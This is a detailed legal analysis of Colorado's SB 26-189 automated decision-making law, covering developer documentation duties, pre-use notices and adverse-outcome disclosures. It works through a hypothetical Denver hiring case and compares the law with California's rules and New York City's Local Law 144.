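Crenshaw argued in October that the condition on agreement "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the tool, so the law would apply more often to more accurate tools. He also argued that the presumption undermines the incentive to have people review decisions.

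The statistical point is correct, and the Denver case shows how strong it is. Suppose the tool picks its ten names at random and the recruiter chooses ten people without looking at the scores. The tool leaves out 77 of the 87 applicants, so anyone the recruiter rejects has an 89 percent chance (77/87) of having been left out by the tool too. If the recruiter had followed the tool, the chance would be 100 percent. Someone who initially thought the recruiter was equally likely to have followed or ignored the tool should therefore raise the probability of following from 50 to only 53 percent after learning that both rejected Solis. Agreement is even weaker evidence that the recruiter followthe tool when both are competent, because they would then select for many of the same qualities.

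The presumption could still be fair. Agreement with the tool was never enough to trigger it, because the decision-maker also had to have seen the output or worked from data the tool had screened. The agreement requirement also protected businesses, because it kept decisions that went against the tool outside the presumption. The Chamber itself proposed replacing that requirement with the factors now used for rebuttal, such as the reviewer's authority and independent review. If those factors defined material influence from the start, the Attorney General would presumably have to prove that the review was inadequate, using the employer's own records and witnesses.

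The argument about incentives is weaker, because an employer rebuts the presumption by carrying out a real review. The rule discourages undocumented reviews. Documenting them is a burden for a small firm, and the Chamber could fairly have asked for a simple form of record, such as a dated list of names.

The consequences of a mistake also matter. If the presumption wrongly covers the Denver employer, the employer has to send Solis an explanation and deal with any request she makes. This doesn't mean the employer discriminated against her, because, as Staney notes, the presumption only decides whether the tool is covered. If the law wrongly leaves the employer out, Solis receives nothing and probably never learns that she had a score.

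### What the reviewer would have decided unaided

Consumer groups focus on that second kind of mistake. In July, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged the Department to close loopholes in the statute, arguing that a corporate "black box" often hides automated harms (EPIC, 2026).

Standard 2's rebuttal is open to the objection EPIC raised at the October hearing, that deployers could avoid responsibility. The employer applies the test to itself before anyone else is involved. If it concludes that its recruiter's judgment outweighed the score, it sends Solis no explanation, and if it believes the same about all its hiring, it posts no notice either. Solis then has nothing to challenge, and the Attorney General could reject the employer's reasoning only after finding out about a tool the employer has not disclosed.

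Even an honest employer may misjudge whether the score affected the outcome in the strict sense. It would have to know what the recruiter would have decided without the score, and a recruiter who has seen the 61 can't reread the file as if it were unscored. People who review automated advice often follow it, so a sincere statement that the score made no difference is weak evidence.

The Department's test partly avoids the problem by looking at the other information in the file. This works well when that information clearly supports one result, as with the four interviewers, but badly for a middling applicant in a crowded field. With ten interviews for 87 people, most of the files are consistent with a rejection, and Solis's file would probably be consistent with an interview as well. The Chamber's objection therefore applies to the rebuttal too, because a file can agree with a rejection without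 having caused it, just as a score can.

The order of events and the whole pool of applicants provide better evidence. A list that the recruiter made before seeing the scores shows directly what the recruiter thought without them. Without such a list, an investigator can compare the ten people invited with the ten whom the tool ranked highest. If the tool had chosen at random and the recruiter had ignored it, the two lists would share about one name on average. A good tool's list would overlap more than that with an independent recruiter's, but if the lists match completely in one hiring round after another, the recruiter is more likely to be following the scores than choosing independently.

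### The 2024 Act and California

Law firms disagree about whether the new threshold is higher than the old one. Ogletree Deakins, which advises employers, considers it higher than the 2024 Act's "substantial factor" test. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that it may be lower. Ogletree Deakins has the stronger argument because the 2024 Act also covered systems that were merely capable of altering an outcome, although "substantial factor" sounds more demanding than "non-de minimis". Standard 2 raises the threshold further by reusing the words "substantial factor" with a stricter meaning than they had in the repealed Act.

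California's threshold is higher still. Its rules apply only when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. This means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" and asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

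The four versions of the Denver case would probably come out as follows, if the same facts arose under each test.

| What the recruiter does | 2024 Act | Standard 1 | Standard 2 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens only the ten highest-scoring files | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reads all 87, records ten names, then sees the scores and keeps to the list | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
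| Reads all 87 without making a record, then invites the ten with the highest scores | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Not covered, if the recruiter really analysed the files |
| Reads all 87, chooses Solis, then drops her because of her score | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The last row shows the main difference between the two states. California's rules don't cover a decision if a recruiter with the necessary knowledge and authority weighs both the file and the score, even if the score is the deciding factor. In Colorado, Solis would still be entitled to an explanation, because the tool changed the result.

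In the third row, Standard 2 brings Colorado closer to California. It refers to other information, subject-matter understanding and authority, which resemble the elements of California's definition of human involvement, so a business could use much the same evidence in both states. But the business would have to prove more in Colorado, where it must overcome a presumption and show that the other information weighed significantly more than the score.

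## What developers must tell deployers

The Denver employer that scored 87 applicants did not build its scoring tool. It knows that Renata Solis scored 61, but the vendor is more likely to know how the tool reached that number and what the tool does badly. Section 6-1-1702 requires the vendor, as the developer, to tell the employer some of this, but SB 26-189 does not require a developer to test its product or make it accurate.

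### The five items

SB 26-189 requires a developer to "make available" five kinds of information to each deployer, in a form that the deployer can reasonably understand and that protects trade secrets. A developer can probably meet this duty by posting the information on a customer website. The August draft of the rules adds detail on most of the five items, and developers should check that detail against the adopted text.

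The vendor must give a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. Under the August draft, the statement must name the types of consequential decision the tool is and is not meant for. The vendor would have to write, for example, that the tool ranks job applicants and is unsuitable for choosing whom to dismiss, not just that it "supports talent decisions."

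The vendor must also describe the **categories of data used to train the tool**, including personal data, "to the extent known", but does not have to provide the data itself. The August draft requires enough detail for a "meaningful understanding", including whether Colorado's privacy law would classify the data as biometric or as sensitive, such as data revealing a person's race or health. Employers have good reason to ask because a tool trained on past hiring decisions may repeat the preferences behind them.

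Developers must disclose only the **limitations and risks** they know about. A vendor that has never compared the scores of older and younger applicants doesn't know whether they differ, so it has nothing to disclose. The 2024 Act would have required developers to document how they had evaluated a system before offering it. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose the methods and results of any testing, and to state if they had done none. The draft rules published with the notice required neither. Stating that no testing took place would take a vendor almost no effort, and an employer that read the statement would know to run its own test.

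Developers must also give deployers **instructions for use, monitoring and meaningful human review**. Under the August draft, a developer "should" include the types of data the tool needs, methods for monitoring both overall results and single outputs, and a way to find the main factors behind an output. Because the draft uses "must" for the statement of uses and the training data, a vendor could treat this list as advice. That would be a problem for the employer, because the statute's definition of meaningful human review requires the reviewer to have access to the principal factors behind the output.

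The last item is the **information reasonably necessary for the deployer's own notices and disclosures** under section 6-1-1704. It may be the most demanding item, because some of it concerns one person. The vendor can put the tool's name and version in a manual, but not why Solis scored 61 or whether the vendor added data from outside her application. The vendor probably has to supply an explanation with each score, or a function that produces one.

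This item omits section 6-1-1705, which contains the rights to correction and human review. A vendor could therefore argue that, beyond providing the general instructions, it need not help the employer respond when Solis uses those rights. In August, the Department asked whether vendors that operate a tool for a deployer should have to help with requests for data and correction.

### When the duty begins

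The duty starts on 1 January 2027, and the statute has no exemption for older products. If an employer is still using a tool it bought in 2023, the vendor must give the employer documents.

Two subsections limit the duty. Under subsection (5), section 6-1-1702 applies when a developer creates a covered ADMT to make consequential decisions, as shown by the developer's intention, documentation, marketing, configuration or contracts. It also applies once the developer learns that a customer is using the tool to make such decisions, if that use is consistent with the "intended and contracted uses". Subsection (3) limits the documents and update notices to uses that match how the tool was marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed.

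A vendor that sells a program for ranking applicants meets both conditions from the start. If a vendor sells shift-planning software and learns that a customer uses the software's punctuality records to choose whom to dismiss, the vendor owes no documents for that use, because knowing about the use is not enough to create the obligation.

A harder case arises when a vendor licenses a document-ranking program "for any lawful business purpose" and later learns that a customer is ranking résumés with it. The use is consistent with the contract, so subsection (5) applies. Under subsection (3), the vendor could argue that it never licensed the program for hiring in particular, but the customer has the better argument, that hiring is a lawful business purpose. If the licence had to mention hiring, the clause about what a developer learns later would add almost nothing, since subsection (5) already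 covers tools contracted for consequential decisions.

The definitions leave unclear when a developer must provide the documents, but the more practical reading is that they should be available on delivery. Instructions are of little use after the tool has been used in its first consequential decision, and subsection (5) supports this reading by referring to the point when a developer "creates" the tool. On a literal reading, however, a tool is covered only through its use in a consequential decision, so there is no deployer to receive documents until the first decision.

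### Companies that are not developers

An employer that builds a résumé ranker for itself or its affiliates is not a developer, as long as it does not make the tool available to others for consequential decisions. It is still a deployer, and must give applicants the same notices and explanations as an employer that bought a tool.

The maker of a component is a developer only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for a covered ADMT. It is also exempt if another company integrated the component without the maker's "actual knowledge". This protects a company that sells a general text-analysis library to thousands of customers and cannot track what each one builds, but it also gives the company a reason to avoid learning how customers use its product.

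An original developer is exempt when an unaffiliated person modifies its product in a way that changes the intended use. If a consultancy turns a customer-survey program into a hiring tool and sells it, the consultancy becomes the developer. Read literally, the exemption could free the original company from its duties to every customer as soon as one of them modified the product in this way. A more sensible reading limits the exemption to the modified version.

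The exclusions can also combine to leave a tool with no developer. If the Denver employer had turned the survey program into a hiring tool itself, the survey company would be exempt because of the employer's modification, and the employer could claim the in-house exclusion because it offers the tool to nobody else. The employer would still have to explain Solis's rejection, but it would have no statutory right to documents from the company that wrote most of the software.

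### Updates and changes of model

A developer must notify each deployer "within a reasonable time" of material updates, intentional and substantial modifications, and changes to the tool's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. A patch, a new version, or a change to default settings or documentation can be a material update, but only if the developer knows or has reason to know that it is likely to materially affect the tool's stated intended use, or its outputs or performance in a way relevant to that use. Cosmetic changes, routine maintenance and bug fixes without such an effect do not count.

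A developer should notify deployers when it discovers a limitation, even if the software has not changed. For example, it should tell them if it discovers in March that its tool misreads two-column résumés, even if the code is the same as in January.

The developer can put the details of an update in public release notes, but only if it also notifies each deployer directly that it has published them. An email with a link would be enough. The statute does not require notice before an update, so an employer could use a new version to reject applicants for some time before learning of the change.

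Some hiring tools depend on a language model that another company runs. If that company replaces the model, the change can be a material update even if the hiring vendor changed nothing in its own code, because the definition includes "associated software" and "model parameters" and does not specify who must make the change. The test is whether the vendor knows or should know that the effect on scores is likely to be material.

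The vendor can check by rescoring old applications. Suppose the new model lowers all 87 scores in Denver by three points. The employer there interviews the ten highest scorers, so it would interview the same ten people. But an employer that interviews everyone with at least 78 points would drop anyone who had scored 78, 79 or 80. If the average instead stays the same but three of the top ten fall below three applicants from outside the top ten, the Denver employer would interview three different people. A vendor therefore has to consider how its customers use the scores before it decides that a change is too small to report.

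A vendor that never rescores anything could still be in breach, because the legal standard includes what it reasonably should have known. It can reduce the risk by contracting for a fixed version of the model and testing any replacement before switching to it.

### Three years of records

Developers must keep records that demonstrate compliance, including version identifiers, changelogs and the update notices they have sent, for at least three years after creating each record. For deployers, the three-year minimum runs from the decision.

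A vendor's record-keeping period can end well before an employer's. If the vendor creates the changelog for a version in January 2027, it can discard the changelog in January 2030, unless another law requires it to keep records longer. An employer that uses the same version to reject an applicant in December 2028 must keep its own records until December 2031. For almost two years, the employer may have the only copy of the vendor's documents, so it should save them when it receives them rather than rely on a link.

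### What a developer may withhold

The statute protects trade secrets and information that state or federal law shields from disclosure. A developer that withholds information the deployer needs for its disclosures must notify the deployer.

The August draft is stricter. It makes those the only two grounds for withholding information and requires the developer to cite its legal authority. If a full answer would reveal a trade secret, the developer must still provide enough information to satisfy the statute without revealing the secret. For example, a developer could keep its scoring formula secret but would have to list the main factors in the score.

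The legislature made a similar distinction in its definition of meaningful human review. The reviewer needs the principal factors behind an output but has no right to source code, trade secrets or model weights (the numbers set during training). This makes it hard for a vendor to argue that the factors are always a trade secret.

### From model provider to employer

Suppose the Denver vendor built its tool on a general-purpose language model from a separate provider. The provider has found in testing that the model summarizes work histories less accurately when job titles are unusual. That finding is relevant to Solis, who dispatched trucks for four years under the title "fleet coordinator", but it may never reach the employer.

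The model provider may not be a developer if it did not market the model for hiring or does not know about the vendor's tool. Even if it is one, section 6-1-1702 requires documents for deployers and does not mention other developers. The provider's customer is the vendor, and the provider may never have heard of the employer.

The Colorado Department of Law tried to close this gap in its August draft with a rule for the "midstream developer", a company that integrates a covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to another developer or a deployer. A midstream developer must "reasonably obtain" the documents for each covered ADMT it integrates and make them all available to the next company in the chain. Byte Back described this as extending obligations to midstream developers. The hiring vendor already had to document its own tool, so the rule adds a duty to collect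 and pass on other companies' documents.

The draft's wording has several loopholes. It refers to documents created under section 6-1-1704, which governs deployers' disclosures, when it presumably means section 6-1-1702. It covers only components that are covered ADMTs, although its example is an application built on general-purpose language models. It describes the customer as one that "further configures" the product before using it, so a vendor could argue that an employer that keeps the default settings is not entitled to the upstream documents. It also does not require the provider to answer the vendor's request.

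Information can also get lost when everyone complies. The vendor might pass on 150 pages about the language model, and recruiters would probably miss the one paragraph on job titles. The duty to disclose known limitations should prevent this. Once the vendor has read that paragraph, it has reason to know that its own tool may undervalue people like Solis, and it must describe that limitation in terms an employer can understand.

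### A usable set of documents

The Denver vendor could write a page of generalities that would satisfy its lawyers, or something a recruiter can act on. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | "Supports better talent decisions" | Ranks applicants against a job description; unsuitable for promotion, pay or dismissal |
| Training data | "A diverse range of sources" | Résumés and hiring results from 40 US employers, 2016–2024; a language model whose training data the vendor knows only in outline |
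| Limitations | "Results may vary" | Rewording a résumé can move its score by four points; the tool undervalues experience under unusual job titles; no comparison of scores by age |
| Instructions | "Use with human oversight" | Read the files just below the interview line; check ten rejected files at random in each hiring round |
| Information for disclosures | "Contact support" | Tool name, version and data sources; a report of the main factors behind each applicant's score |

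The lowest score among the ten people interviewed was 78. If rewording a résumé can move its score by four points, an applicant who scored 75 might have scored 79 with better wording, so the recruiter has a reason to open the files scored from 74 to 77. Solis scored 61, too low for that check to help her. The note on job titles could help her, because a reviewer who has read it would know to look at what a fleet coordinator actually did.

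The employer cannot sue under SB 26-189 if the vendor supplies only vague information, so it would do better to require usable information in the purchase contract. The vendor also has an incentive to provide it, because complying with section 6-1-1702 can affect its position in a discrimination case when a customer misuses the tool.

### How much detail is enough

Developers and deployers want different things from these rules, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaks for both. According to Crenshaw, the October draft required deployers to name their sources of personal data, including individual data brokers, and presumed that deployers know which sources their vendors use. An employer subject to that rule would need to get the names from its vendor. Crenshaw objected that businesses with complex vendor relationships may be unable to trace every source, and that naming sources could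 expose trade secrets and create fraud and security risks. He asked that deployers be allowed to disclose categories of sources instead.

The statute supports his point about the presumption, because it requires a deployer to pass on these details only to the extent that the developer provides them. Reporting by category would let the vendor avoid naming its suppliers, but Solis might then be unable to find out which broker supplied a wrong entry about her.

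The trade-secret argument is strongest for formulas and supplier lists, and much weaker for a tool's limitations. A competitor gains little from learning that a tool misreads two-column résumés, although the vendor may lose a sale. A confidentiality agreement can protect much of what only the employer needs to see, but not the details the employer must pass on to applicants.

Crenshaw also complained that the Department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The complaint is reasonable, especially on behalf of small vendors that update their products often. But a vendor can write one set of documents for all its customers, which is likely cheaper than having each customer investigate the tool.

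The Chamber proposed staged compliance dates as a fallback if a general delay was not granted, with the highest-impact duties, such as meaningful human review, taking effect first. Developers would have to provide their documents even earlier, because a reviewer needs to know a tool's limitations and main factors before the review can count as meaningful.

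## Notice before a decision

The vendor gives its documents to the employer, not to the people its tool scores. An applicant like Renata Solis first learns of the tool from the employer's pre-use notice, which can be very short.

### What the notice must say and when

Under section 6-1-1704(1), a deployer must give clear and conspicuous notice before it uses a covered ADMT to materially influence a decision. The notice must tell people that the deployer has used, or will use, such a tool in a decision about them, and it must include instructions for getting more information.

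Under subsection (2), a deployer complies by maintaining a prominent public notice that people can reasonably reach at the points where they deal with the business. A link is enough if it is reasonably close to the interaction or transaction. The deployer does not have to write to people individually, prove that anyone read the notice, or ask anyone to agree to it.

The deadline depends on when the tool affects the decision, not on when the person applies. Suppose applications for a job close on 15 January, and the employer buys a scoring tool on 18 January and runs it two days later. Few applicants would see a notice added to the job page on the 18th, because they have no reason to return to it. But the employer could still comply by emailing every applicant before it uses the scores. The law covers any decision made from 1 January 2027, so an employer could also use email to notify people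 who applied in December 2026 and are still waiting for an answer.

It is unclear whether an applicant can use the notice's instructions for obtaining more information before a decision. The details that section 6-1-1704 lets people request, such as the tool's name, version and developer, appear only in subsection (3), which applies after an adverse outcome. If Solis reads the notice and asks for the tool's name on the day she applies, the employer can probably wait to answer until it has rejected her. On that reading, the instructions in the notice add little, since a rejected applicant receives them again with the explanation. An employer loses almost nothing by answering early, because it needs to have the details ready anyway.

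NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, asked the Department of Law to confirm that a company may put the pre-use notice in its existing privacy notice if the privacy notice is reasonably close to the relevant interaction. The statute does not prohibit this, and lenders and schools can already combine some notices. But a sentence deep in a privacy policy is neither prominent nor conspicuous, even if the policy is one click away. A link beside the application form that is labelled "How we use software in hiring" and goes directly to the relevant paragraph would have a much better chance of complying.

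### What the notice can leave out

In its notice, a Colorado deployer can omit the tool's name, the data it uses, how it works, how much its output counts toward the decision, and what part a person plays. The deployer does not have to offer a way to opt out. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's pre-use notice must cover most of these points.

| Matter | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
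| Deadline | Before the tool influences the decision | At or before collection of the personal information |
| Categories of personal information that affect the output | Not required | Required |
| Type of output and how the business uses it | Not required | Required |
| Whether the output is the only factor, and the human's role | Not required | Required |
| Right to opt out and the alternative process | No such right under SB 26-189 | Required, subject to exceptions |
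| Right to information about the tool | Instructions for obtaining it | The right and how to use it |
| Ban on retaliation | Not required | Required |

The difference is smaller for job applicants than it looks in the table. A California business can offer a human appeal after the decision instead of an opt-out. In a hiring or admission decision, it doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess a person's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer could probably rely on this exception for a score that measures only how well Solis would dispatch trucks. The exception is harder to apply to a score that also predicts whether she will leave within a year, because that prediction isn't a measure of ability.

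California's rules also exclude many small employers. They cover a business only if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A Denver trucking company with revenue of $12 million might meet none of these conditions, but in Colorado it would still have to post a notice, and so would a nonprofit.

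Consumer groups wanted Colorado's notice to resemble California's and in some respects go further. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for a description of the system's purpose, the information it assesses, the weight it gives each kind of information, its training data and the procedures for testing it. They also wanted businesses to notify people when a change to a system affects them.

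Some of the requested information would help an applicant before she applies. If Solis knew that the tool relied heavily on job titles, she could explain that a "fleet coordinator" dispatches trucks. But publishing exact weights would let applicants tailor their résumés to the tool, and a notice with all the requested items could run to several pages. A sentence naming the main kinds of information the tool uses would give Solis most of the benefit.

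EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay also asked that deployers tell people about their right to opt out under a separate law, the Colorado Privacy Act. This would help some tenants and borrowers, but not Solis, because that act excludes job applicants.

### Plain language, disability access and small screens

SB 26-189 requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. Rule 3.2 in the August draft adds standards for everything a deployer sends or shows to consumers under the law, including the later explanation and replies to requests. Businesses should check the wording below against the adopted rules.

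The draft requires notices to use plain, straightforward language without technical or legal jargon, and directs deployers to consider the vulnerabilities of the people who will receive them. The sentence "We utilize a covered ADMT to materially influence consequential decisions" follows the statute closely, but few applicants would understand it.

For an online notice, a deployer must follow recognized accessibility standards, such as the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, version 2.2. A blind applicant whose software reads pages aloud cannot use a notice that exists only as a picture of text. For an offline notice, the deployer must explain how a person with a disability can get the information in another format.

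The notice must also be readable on every kind of device people use to deal with the business, including phones. An employer that puts the notice in a side column should check that the column still appears on a small screen.

The languages required for the notice depend on the business's existing practice. An employer that advertises jobs in English and Spanish must provide the notice in both. One that advertises only in English doesn't have to translate it under the draft rule, but the statute's requirement still applies because a rule cannot cancel it. Adding a line in Spanish with a telephone number would be an inexpensive precaution.

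Finally, the notice must be accurate and not misleading. This may be the most useful standard for applicants, because it limits how much an employer can play down the tool.

### A notice for the Denver job

The employer that received 87 applications for a dispatcher's job could put this notice directly above the "Apply" button:

> **A computer program helps decide who gets an interview for this job.** It scores every application. A recruiter reads only the applications with the highest scores.
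>
> If we turn you down, we will write to you within 30 days to explain the program's role and your rights. To ask how to get more information about the program, or to get this notice in another format, call 303-555-0142.
>
> *Para recibir este aviso en español, llame al 303-555-0142.*

The statute requires only the opening sentence and the instructions for getting more information. The employer's lawyers might cut the sentence about the recruiter because it could discourage people from applying and would need changing if the recruiter started reading every file.

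They could leave it out, but they couldn't replace it with "Software assists our recruiters, who carefully consider every application." The recruiter never opens 77 of the 87 files, so that statement would be false. "Software assists our recruiters" is literally true but could mislead, because most readers would assume a recruiter looks at their application.

All 87 applicants are entitled to this notice, including the one who gets the job. The law requires no other notice for her, because the later explanation goes only to people who receive an adverse outcome.

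### Applying through a job board

Suppose Solis finds the Denver job on a commercial job board and applies through the board's own form. She never visits the employer's website, so a notice there is not reasonably accessible at the point where she applies.

The employer doesn't control the board's form, but it writes the advertisement and can put the notice there. If the board's phone app shows only the first few lines and hides the rest behind a "Show more" button, a notice at the bottom is hardly prominent. The employer could also send the notice in an automatic email confirming each application, as long as the email goes out before the score affects the decision. This would satisfy subsection (1) even if the advertisement did not satisfy subsection (2).

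If a job board ranks the applicants and the employer interviews the first ten, the employer is still a deployer because it uses the ranking to choose. The board is probably the developer, and it may also be a deployer if it decides which applications the employer receives. A general statement on the board that "employers may use automated tools" would not be a safe substitute for the employer's notice, because the statute requires notice that the deployer itself used or will use such a tool.

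An employer may not realize that the order in which it sees applicants is a ranking. The board's documents should make this clear, and the employer should ask the board about it before advertising.

### Scored without applying

Some recruiting tools search public profiles for people who might suit a job. Suppose a tool scores 5,000 Colorado profiles, including Solis's, and a recruiter contacts the 20 highest scorers. Solis is not among them and doesn't know the job exists.

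Solis could be a consumer, because the definition includes anyone whose opportunity in Colorado a business evaluates in a consequential decision. The recruiter has also arguably made a decision about her selection for a job. The employer would reply that it was only advertising the job or searching for candidates, and the law excludes "advertising" and "search". That argument is stronger here than for a recruiter who ranks applicants, because Solis has not asked the employer for anything.

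If the exclusion does not apply, the public-posting option does not suit this case well. It refers to "points of consumer interaction", and Solis has had no interaction with the employer. She would see a notice on its careers page only by chance. The employer would then have to comply with subsection (1) by notifying 5,000 people, most of whom it would never contact again. The legislature probably did not intend this, which gives a court some reason to read the exclusion broadly. Under a broad reading, however, people whom a tool repeatedly passes over would never find out.

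Existing employees are an easier case. If a company scores its 300 staff to choose whom to promote, the decision is about all of them, whether or not they applied. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, an analysis by employment lawyers, reads the law as covering both internal and external hiring. An obvious place for the notice is the staff website where employees see their schedules and pay. A notice on the company's public job page would not be enough, because employees seldom have reason to look there.

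### What happened in New York City

New York City has required hiring notices under Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must post a notice with the job listing, get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year and publish the results.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and recorded what a job seeker would experience. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted audits and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices.

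These figures are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law. If one in ten did, the 13 notices would represent a third of the employers that owed one, but if half did, less than 7%. New York lets employers judge whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it did not apply. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance".

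Later work has not settled the number. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studied the bias audits rather than the notices. Official reviews are not a reliable substitute either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's audit suggested the city's own checks may have missed violations.

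Colorado shares New York's main weakness, because an employer that decides its tool did not materially influence its decisions posts nothing.

New York's results are a poor forecast for Colorado for other reasons too. A New York employer has to pay for an audit and publish figures that a rejected applicant's lawyer might use, while a Colorado employer can write its notice in an afternoon without revealing anything about bias. The Colorado employer still has some reason not to give notice, because doing so comes close to admitting that the law covers its tool and that it owes explanations to the people it rejects. The New York count also dates from the law's early months, when some employers may still have been working out what to do.

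Even a posted notice may not help much. Consumer Reports, one of the organizations behind the New York study, says in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Colorado's requirement to post near the point of interaction should make notices easier to find. It does less to make them useful, since an applicant who dislikes the tool can do little except not apply, and if most large employers use similar tools, she would soon have few other places to work.

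The notices may be more useful to investigators. In New York, the students had no list of employers that used covered tools. In Colorado, a vendor must notify each deployer of material updates and keep those notices for three years, so its records should show who its customers are. The Attorney General could check those customers' job pages and ask any that had not posted a notice why not. This would miss employers that had built their own tools.

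## Disclosure after an adverse outcome

The Denver employer told all 87 applicants in a public notice that a program would help decide who got an interview. It must now write to the 77 people it turned down, including Renata Solis, because each has had an adverse outcome.

### What counts as an adverse outcome

Under SB 26-189, adverse outcomes include both refusals and poor terms. A refusal is a decision that denies, ends, or materially reduces or restricts a person's access to an opportunity or service, or their eligibility, selection or pay. A price or wage counts only if it is materially worse than what the business offers to "similarly situated consumers" and is likely to limit, delay, deny or otherwise fundamentally alter the person's access.

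The law does not explain who is similarly situated. In the August draft's example, a landlord charged a tenant a $2,500 deposit because she had no recent rental history. The landlord could argue that she should be compared with other tenants who have no rental history, and that they all paid $2,500 too. The draft compared her with everyone who rented an apartment of the same size. That is the better reading, because otherwise a business could defend any surcharge by comparing a person only with others who paid it.

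An award can also be an adverse outcome if it is smaller than the person applied for. In another of the draft's examples, a student applies for a scholarship worth up to full tuition plus room and board. A program awards half the tuition, or $16,850 in the first year, and nothing for room and board. The draft requires the school to explain why the student did not get the rest. If a school gave 5 students the full award and 195 a partial one, it could have to give each of the 195 an explanation.

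Lenders want a narrower definition of "adverse outcome". AFSA, the trade association for consumer lenders, argued in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) that sending an overdue card debt to collections is not an adverse outcome, because the customer's failure to pay had already affected her access to the account. The argument has some force, since a referral to collections doesn't by itself take away credit, but it is weaker if the bank closes the account at the same time. AFSA also warned that lenders might stop using software to raise credit limits if each increase could trigger a disclosure. That seems unlikely, because a customer whose limit goes up has had no adverse outcome.

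CCIA, the technology trade group, also asked the Department of Law to narrow the definition, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for clarification.

### What the employer owes within 30 days

Section 6-1-1704(3) requires the employer to give Solis:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the role the tool played in it;
- instructions and a simple process for requesting more information, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used;
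- an explanation of her rights to correct her data and to ask for human review, and how to use them.

The 30 days run from the decision, even if the employer tells the applicant later. If the recruiter settled the interview list on 8 March 2027, the deadline is 7 April. Under the August draft, a disclosure counts as given when the employer sends it, so a letter posted on 7 April is on time even if it arrives on the 10th. Some employers may say they have not decided about the other applicants until someone accepts the job. That is plausible if the recruiter might really go back to those files, but it would be hard to maintain about someone whose file nobody intends to open.

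California requires a business to explain more than Colorado's statute does, but only when a person asks under a right of access. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business must explain the tool's purpose, how the tool processed the person's information, what output it produced and how the business used the output.

On a narrow reading of the law, the Denver employer could describe the decision and the tool's role in two sentences: "We did not select you for an interview. A computer program scored the applications, and a recruiter read only those with the highest scores." Solis would learn that the program affected the decision, but not why it gave her a low score. The Attorney General's rules deal mainly with that omission.

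### What the rules add

The table compares the statute with the Colorado Department of Law's August draft. Where the adopted rules differ, employers should follow them.

| Matter | Statute | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's role | Plain-language description | Also the tool's specific purpose and the role of any human reviewers and other tools |
| Reasons for the outcome | Not mentioned | Principal reasons, with specificity |
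| Inferences | Not mentioned | Each inference behind a principal reason, and the data that produced it |
| Score or profile | Not mentioned | The person's score or profile and the data behind it, if a principal reason rests on it |
| Automatic denial | Not mentioned | The factor that caused it |
| Missing information | Not mentioned | The fact that information was missing, and what the business would need |
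| Effective date | Not mentioned | Required where there is one, as when a subsidy ends |
| Delivery | Accessible to people with disabilities or limited English | In writing, by two methods if the business has two |
| Data sources | On request, as far as the developer supplied the information | Each source by name, including the original source behind a data broker |
| Inability to explain the tool's influence | Not mentioned | A failure to comply |

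An inference is a conclusion the tool generates about a person. If the Denver tool had predicted that Solis would leave within a year, and the employer rejected her partly for that reason, the employer would have to tell her about the prediction and the data used to make it. In a more troubling example from the draft, an employer rejects an applicant because a tool inferred her socioeconomic status from her work history and location. The draft states that its examples do not imply that using such information is lawful.

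An automatic-denial factor, such as a credit score of 580 or a felony conviction three years earlier, is enough by itself to deny an application. It is therefore also the principal reason for the denial, so naming it adds almost no work, although AFSA objected that the statute does not mention automatic denials.

AFSA has a better argument about incomplete applications. It regards rejecting a form with a blank income field as basic intake, which needs no such explanation. But a program can also treat an application as incomplete because it can't read the file. An applicant may list every job she has held in a two-column résumé and not know that the program found none of them. The draft would require the employer to tell her what was missing, though the employer could ignore her reply unless she asked for human review.

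The draft's standard for specificity is fairly low. It rejects "internal standards or policies" as a reason but accepts "credit score and length of employment", and even "health condition information", which identify the kind of information without explaining what was wrong with it. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill uses the example of an employer that tells an applicant it considered "employment information", which gives the applicant nothing specific to check. If the employer instead explained that the applicant's record showed four months of relevant experience and it wanted twelve, the applicant could check the record or question how the employer had applied its criterion.

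Thornhill filed that comment in response to the October draft and asked for reasons specific to each decision, which suggests that the Department had not yet addressed the criticism. The October draft also moved the rule on naming data sources from Rule 6.6 to Rule 7.6 and strengthened it by adding a presumption that a deployer knows those sources.

Requiring two delivery methods would mean at least 154 messages for the 77 rejected applicants in Denver. Crenshaw objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this would be expensive for employers with thousands of applicants. The cost need not be high, because the August draft accepts an email plus a message through the employer's own messaging service. The legal objection is stronger, since nothing in the statute suggests that one message is insufficient.

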